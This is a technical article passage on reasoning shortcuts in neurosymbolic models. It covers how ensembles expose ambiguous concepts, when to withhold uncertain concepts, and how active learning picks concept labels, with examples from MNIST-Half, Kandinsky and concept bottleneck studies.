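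An ensemble can also find one shortcut and miss another. In a small example from *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, the only training sums are 0 + 3 and 1 + 2. One member may read all four digits correctly while another swaps 1 and 2. Both would read 0 and 3 correctly, so the ensemble would look certain about those digits, even though swapping them would also keep the sums right.

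A task with more independent ambiguities requires more ensemble members. If a task has ten, each with two equally likely meanings, five independent runs have a (15/16)¹⁰, or about 52%, chance of finding both meanings of every ambiguity. Ten runs raise the chance to 98%. The reward for disagreement in bears should improve these odds, unless its weight is so low that the members still converge on one shortcut.

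A developer can look for missed shortcuts without training more members by applying the quick exchange test to a trained member's output instead of to the intended map. If exchanging two concepts leaves label accuracy unchanged, the labels don't determine either concept. BDD-OIA has 21 concepts, so there are only 210 pairs to try. The test misses shortcuts that aren't simple exchanges, such as those in MNIST-Half.

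### False alarms

Members can disagree about a dark shape by the kerb simply because the image is unclear. The developer can check for this by repeating the ranking on clear images, such as those taken in daylight. Disagreement caused by poor visibility should mostly disappear, but a member that has learned to call pedestrians red lights will still do so.

Undertrained ensemble members also disagree, because they haven't learned to recognise the concepts. Plain DeepProbLog got only 71% of the familiar sums right on MNIST-Even-Odd, so some of the differences between such models are likely to be ordinary errors. The developer can train the members for longer and compare them only on examples where they all predict the correct task label. Disagreement caused by unfinished training should then shrink. On BDD-OIA, this check can't completely rule out ordinary errors, because F1 on the driving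 actions stays around 70%.

A model that has learned nothing can have the same entropy as one that is aware of shortcuts, as the previous section showed for the parity task. Label accuracy distinguishes the two, because the model that has learned nothing predicts only about 50% of labels correctly.

Rewarding disagreement too strongly can push members away from correct concepts. This happened in the one-digit task, where a drop in label accuracy revealed the problem. A milder case is harder to notice. If one of five members misreads every 0, the average still gives "0" a probability of 0.8, so the ensemble's label is right, but the entropy rises to 0.50 and the digit looks ambiguous.

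To detect this, one can check the dissenting member's own labels on the inputs where it disagrees. If they are right, its interpretation is a genuine alternative. If they are mostly wrong, training has pushed it away from a correct concept. Retraining with a smaller reward is a weaker test, because real disagreement may also disappear if the members converge on one shortcut.

### What agreement does and does not prove

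Marconato and colleagues prove that a mixture of maps has zero entropy for a combination of concepts exactly when all the maps in the mixture give the same output for it. This result covers only the maps that the ensemble has learned, so another compatible map may give a different output.

Agreement between runs is still evidence that a concept is not open, but its strength depends on how evenly runs would divide between the meanings if the concept were open. Suppose a developer initially gives a concept a 50% chance of being open, and ten independent runs then agree on it. If runs would learn either of two meanings equally often for an open concept, the probability that it is open falls to 0.2%. If 90% of runs would learn the same meaning, the probability falls only to 26%. The developer usually doesn't know how runs would divide, so only an analysis of the rules and data can establish that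 a concept is identifiable.

Even that analysis assumes that the rules are right. Suppose the rules require stopping only for a red light, but some training images labelled "stop" show a stop sign instead. To get these labels right, every member has to predict a red light. The members will all do so with full confidence, and rewarding disagreement can't help, because no other prediction gives the right label.

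The algorithm in *Constraint-Based Analysis* returns an error if the intended map violates a constraint. This would expose rules that omit stop signs if the developer included an example with one, but someone who forgot stop signs in the rules may also forget them in the examples. Repeated label errors on clear images are another hint, although a flexible network may hide the problem by learning the wrong concept.

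If the model also learns the rules, agreement about concepts is even weaker evidence that they are correct. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) studies joint reasoning shortcuts, in which wrong concepts, wrong rules or both lead to correct labels. In an example from Marconato and colleagues' overview, a model must predict whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data contain every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. One model got all the training labels right but predicted −1 for the missing kind.

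A rule that subtracts the second parity from the first would behave this way even if every concept were correct, so developers who learn the rules should also compare the members' final answers on new combinations. This check is still necessary with the usual remedies, since *Shortcuts and Identifiability* found that existing methods often fail to identify the concepts and rules even when combined with several of these remedies.

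### Deciding what to withhold

A developer doesn't have to withhold answers on the original task when some concepts are uncertain, because all accurate members give the same label there. Deciding whether to withhold answers matters when someone reads the concepts as an explanation or reuses them under new rules. Marconato and colleagues describe avoiding untrustworthy concepts as the most immediate benefit of awareness, but they didn't measure how many errors it would prevent.

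For explanations, the simplest policy is to show a concept only when the accurate members agree on it and the rules allow only one value for it. On MNIST-Half, the model would then withhold every 2, 3 and 4, or about 57% of the digits, but it could still report the sum.

Withholding every open concept can be too strict for a new task. If the task is to subtract a 3 from a 4, the three compatible maps compute 4 − 3, 3 − 2 and 2 − 1, so the answer is always 1 even though both digits are open. For 1 + 3, the maps give 4, 3 and 2, so the model should abstain. The developer should therefore apply the new rules to each member's concepts and compare the resulting answers. Averaging each digit's probabilities first would lose track of which digit values occur together, and the correct answer to 4 − 3 would get a probability of only 1/3.

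The level of agreement to require depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a wrong answer is 100 times as bad as asking a person, the model should answer only when it is at least 99% likely to be right. But the share of members that give a particular answer is a poor estimate of that probability, because it depends on the random seeds and the reward for disagreement. In the ambulance example, braking is safer if even one accurate member predicts a pedestrian.

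## Choosing which concepts to have people label

Withholding uncertain concepts keeps people from relying on them, but the shortcuts stay in the model. Concept labels can remove shortcuts, but they are expensive, so developers have to choose which ones to ask for. A shortcut-aware model helps because it is most uncertain about the concepts that the training data don't determine.

The usual procedure is a loop known as active learning. Developers score a pool of inputs by the model's uncertainty, have people label the concepts in the highest-scoring ones, retrain the model and repeat. In their 2024 paper, Marconato and colleagues propose two scores:

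- **The entropy of the whole concept combination for an input.** People then label every concept in the chosen inputs.
- **The entropy of a single concept for an input.** People then label only that concept.

They say both take little compute. For a bears ensemble, that is true of single-concept entropies, but on large tasks the joint entropy needs an approximation, as the KL term does in training.

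### What one label is worth on MNIST-Half

Three maps fit the training sums of MNIST-Half, the identity and two shortcuts. If each has a probability of one third, it takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information to find out which is right. The value of a label is the amount by which it reduces this uncertainty on average:

| Digit in the image | Identity reads | Shortcut A reads | Shortcut B reads | Value of a label |
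|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.58 bits |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.58 bits |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.58 bits |

Labelling a 0 or a 1 rules out no mappings, but labelling a single 2 rules out every mapping except the identity, and so also determines how to read a 3 and a 4.

This works because one network reads every digit separately. A network that reads whole pairs has 24 compatible maps, or 4.58 bits of uncertainty. Labelling the pair 2 + 3 removes 2 bits of that uncertainty but gives no information about 2 + 4, so developers need a labelled example of each of the three kinds of pair that are still ambiguous. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues suggest processing inputs separately where possible, so that labels carry over to other combinations. The prototypes in *Right for the Right Reasons* similarly tie all similar-looking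 images to the same labelled example.

Random labelling would also do well on MNIST-Half. About 57% of the digits are open, so the chance that ten random digits include no open ones is about 0.02%. Choosing by uncertainty saves more labels when the open concepts are rare. If 3% of dashcam images show a cyclist, it takes about 33 random images on average to find one.

### Why ten uncertain images may answer one question

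Unclear images also have high entropy, so it is better to rank images by the ensemble members' disagreement, as in the previous section. This disagreement is the expected information gain, which is how much a label would reveal on average about which member is right.

The disagreement score is still calculated for each image separately. Labelling one image of a 2 provides 1.58 bits, and labelling ten provides no more, because the first label identifies the map. On MNIST-Even-Odd, labelling one even digit and one odd digit is enough to identify the right map among 36. But if the members disagree slightly more about odd digits, the ten highest-scoring images may all show odd digits. Six maps would then remain after ten labels, the same number as after one.

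Developers can avoid this by choosing the images in a batch one at a time:

1. Pick the image with the most disagreement.
2. Put members that read it the same way into one group.
3. Pick the image on which members of the same group disagree most, and split the groups accordingly.
4. Stop when no image would split a group.

On MNIST-Half, a single image of a 2 separates members with different maps, and no further image splits the groups. Each new image must split at least one group to help tell members apart, so an ensemble of five needs at most four images per batch if its members are certain. More images are useful only if the network needs extra examples to learn what a concept looks like.

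Other projects use simpler methods to vary the images they label. *Concepts Worth Having* draws a random set of images and applies the uncertainty score only within that set, so that the labels don't cluster around a few similar images. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) uses batches of 25 images, some that activate the network's unit for a concept and some that don't. It also spreads the images across class labels and annotates up to 1,000 per concept. When looking for shortcuts, it is useful to include images in which the model doesn't detect the concept, because a model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights may never output "pedestrian".

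If a solver can list the compatible maps, developers can plan the labels before training any ensemble. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* describes a greedy repair algorithm that adds constraints until only the intended map is left, which takes at most one round per alternative map. A concept label can serve as a constraint, and on MNIST-Half one label removes both alternatives. The paper also proves that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, so on large tasks developers will usually have to settle for a good set of labels instead of the smallest one.

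### The Kandinsky experiment

Marconato and colleagues tested uncertainty-based labelling on a version of Kandinsky, a puzzle about coloured shapes. Each puzzle has three images of three objects, and each object is a red, blue or yellow square, circle or triangle. The first two images share a pattern, such as "all the same colour", and the model has to predict whether the third image follows it. The training set has 4,000 puzzles, or 36,000 objects. The network receives each object separately, already cut out of its image, and predicts its shape and colour.

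The rules don't mention any particular colour or shape, so the task has many shortcuts. The network can permute the three colours, permute the three shapes, and use its colour outputs for shapes and its shape outputs for colours. These changes alone give 3! × 3! × 2 = 72 compatible maps. The paper illustrates another shortcut, in which the model derives the shape from the colour, classifying every red object as a square, every blue one as a circle and every yellow one as a triangle.

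The experiment began with all concept labels hidden except those of ten red squares. Without these ten labels, DeepProbLog couldn't learn the puzzle. With them, it reached the best possible label accuracy, but by learning a shortcut. In each round, the researchers revealed the shape and colour of ten more objects, chosen in one of three ways:

- **Bears:** the ten objects with the highest entropy over the nine combinations of shape and colour, averaged over five members
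- **Plain DeepProbLog:** the ten objects with the highest entropy according to a single model
- **Random:** ten random objects, also with a single model.

With bears, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 queries, or about 0.14% of the training objects. Choosing concepts by plain uncertainty did no better than choosing them at random, and concept accuracy levelled off at around 75% with both. Label accuracy was high in all three cases.

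Marconato and colleagues think plain DeepProbLog failed because it estimates its concept uncertainty poorly. A model that has converged on one shortcut is almost as certain about the objects it gets wrong as about those it gets right. The small differences in entropy probably reflect how easy an object is to recognise, which has little to do with whether its label would expose the shortcut.

The result is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing better labels. No ensemble received randomly chosen labels, so some of the gain may come from averaging five networks. The concept labels also had different weights in the training loss, 25 for plain DeepProbLog and 10 for bears. The reward for disagreement had a weight of only 0.01, compared with 0.8 on the digit tasks, so much of the variety among the ensemble's members may come from their different random seeds.

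The experiment also covers only one synthetic dataset, with objects already separated from their background. The ensemble needed ten labels to start, so it wasn't trained entirely without concept supervision. The 2026 overview suggests that a diffusion model's uncertainty could guide labelling too, but the experiment it cites used bears.

Most of the ten starting labels are redundant. One labelled red square reduces the 72 maps to 8, and the other nine labels rule out no more. All ten also fit the shortcut that derives shape from colour. Labelling a red circle and a blue circle would rule out that shortcut and leave only the correct map. The network probably needs more than two further examples to learn the shapes, but more varied examples might have reduced the number of queries below 50.

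### Results from concept bottleneck models

Researchers have also tested active labelling on concept bottleneck models, which usually learn to predict labels from concepts instead of using given rules. These tests compare ways of choosing which concepts to label for the same kind of model, but they don't measure how well a method resolves reasoning shortcuts.

*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to predict which of two chatbot responses people prefer, based on ten concepts such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Each query is about which response is better on one concept. Over five random seeds, choosing queries by expected information gain raised concept accuracy fastest. A score that combined a concept's predicted variance with its influence on the predicted preference came second. Choosing the concepts with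 the highest predicted variance performed about the same as choosing at random.

This fits the distinction between entropy and information, since predicted variance can be high simply because a comparison is hard to judge. Preference accuracy was similar for all methods. The labels came from a GPT-4o-based judge, so the experiment doesn't show how the method works with human annotators. The printed formula for information gain has its two terms in the wrong order, so maximising it as printed would select the least informative labels.

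*Concepts Worth Having* gives less reason for optimism. Its model starts with 40 fully labelled images and receives another 60 images' worth of concept labels in each of five rounds. For the active version, the researchers draw 95 random images per round and label only the most uncertain concepts in them. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces with 39 concepts, this means choosing 2,340 of 3,705 possible labels. The table shows the final concept F1 with two pretrained image models, CLIP and DINO, averaged over three runs:

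| Dataset | CLIP, active | CLIP, random | DINO, active | DINO, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d (rendered objects) | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Derma (skin lesions) | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| CUB (birds) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The paper claims that active choice helps with both image models, but in these final scores it is slightly better only with CLIP. With DINO it is worse on three datasets and equal on the fourth. One reason may be that the rule labelled 63% of the concepts in every random draw, which left little choice about which ones to label.

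The best way to choose concepts may also depend on the number of labels. *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (2026) notes that how well different strategies work depends strongly on the labelling budget. It attributes this to changes in what limits the model's performance as labels accumulate, and argues that pretrained models go through these changes sooner. A rule that works for the first 50 labels may therefore work poorly for the next 500.

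### Whole inputs or single concepts

Labelling every concept in an image is convenient when opening and understanding the image takes most of the annotator's time, but many of the answers may be redundant. In a 2 + 3 pair, the label for the 2 determines how to read the 3. On BDD-OIA, labelling a whole image requires 21 answers, including some about concepts that the training data already identify.

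Scoring whole inputs also favours crowded scenes, because their entropy includes uncertainty about many concepts. An image with five uncertain but unimportant details can outrank one with a single uncertain pedestrian. Single-concept queries avoid this and let developers put the important concepts first. According to the 2026 overview, some confusions, such as between types of obstacle, may not matter for later tasks, but pedestrians and red lights must be told apart. For Kandinsky, each query covered both concepts of one object, a compromise between whole-input and single-concept queries.

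### Reweighting or retraining the members

If a member of the ensemble has already learned the right map, developers can use new labels without retraining. They multiply each member's weight by the probability it gave to the annotator's answer, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.

Suppose an ensemble has five members trained on MNIST-Half, of which one learned the identity, two learned the first shortcut and two learned the second. Each member gives its preferred reading of a digit a probability of 0.96 and each of the other four readings 0.01. When a person labels a 2, the identity member's weight rises from 0.20 to 0.96 / (0.96 + 4 × 0.01) = 0.96. A second label on any open digit raises it above 0.999.

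Reweighting fails if no member learned the identity map, and none of the 15 plain models trained on MNIST-Half did. Every member would then give the correct answer a probability of about 0.01. A developer who sees such a low value on a clear image knows to retrain. Reweighting also becomes less useful as the number of ambiguities grows. Ten independent ambiguities with two meanings each allow 1,024 maps, so an ensemble of 20 is unlikely to include a member that is right about all ten.

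Retraining adds a loss on the labelled concepts to each member's objective. It can produce maps that no member had learned, but a flexible network may fit the labelled images and keep its shortcut on the rest. The reward for disagreement could encourage this, because it still increases when a new member classifies unlabelled 2s differently from the other members. Developers should therefore check whether the retrained members agree on *unlabelled* images of the concept. If they don't, a larger weight on the concept labels or a smaller reward for disagreement may help.

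### Annotator error

Treating every label as certain is risky when only a few labels determine which candidates are eliminated. If an annotator mislabels a 2 as a "3", strict elimination discards the identity and keeps Shortcut A.

Suppose annotators are wrong 10% of the time and their errors are spread evenly over the other four digits. A label for a 2 then gives about 1.17 bits of information instead of 1.58. After one answer of "2", the identity map has a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 2 × 0.025) ≈ 95%, and after a second, independent answer of "2", it has a probability of 99.8%. When a label would eliminate many maps, asking a second person about the same concept therefore protects against annotator errors with only one extra label.

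A second label helps less if the annotators tend to make the same mistakes. Entropy-based selection makes this more likely, because it favours unclear images that people also find hard to read. Among images that would separate the maps equally well, developers should choose the clearest. Repeated labels from a pretrained model may also all contain the same systematic error.

### When to stop

Agreement among the ensemble members isn't enough reason to stop labeling, since retraining may have moved them all to the same remaining shortcut. If a solver can handle the task, developers can add the labels to its constraints and check whether any alternative map remains. On MNIST-Half, one correct label for a 2 rules out every alternative. This shows that the labels are enough to identify the map, but not that the network has learned it.

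To check the network, developers need a separate set of randomly chosen images with concept labels. If the network makes no mistakes on 100 independent examples of a concept, its error rate on that concept is below about 3% with 95% confidence. The images labelled during active learning can't replace this set, because the network has trained on them and the selection rule favoured unusual cases.
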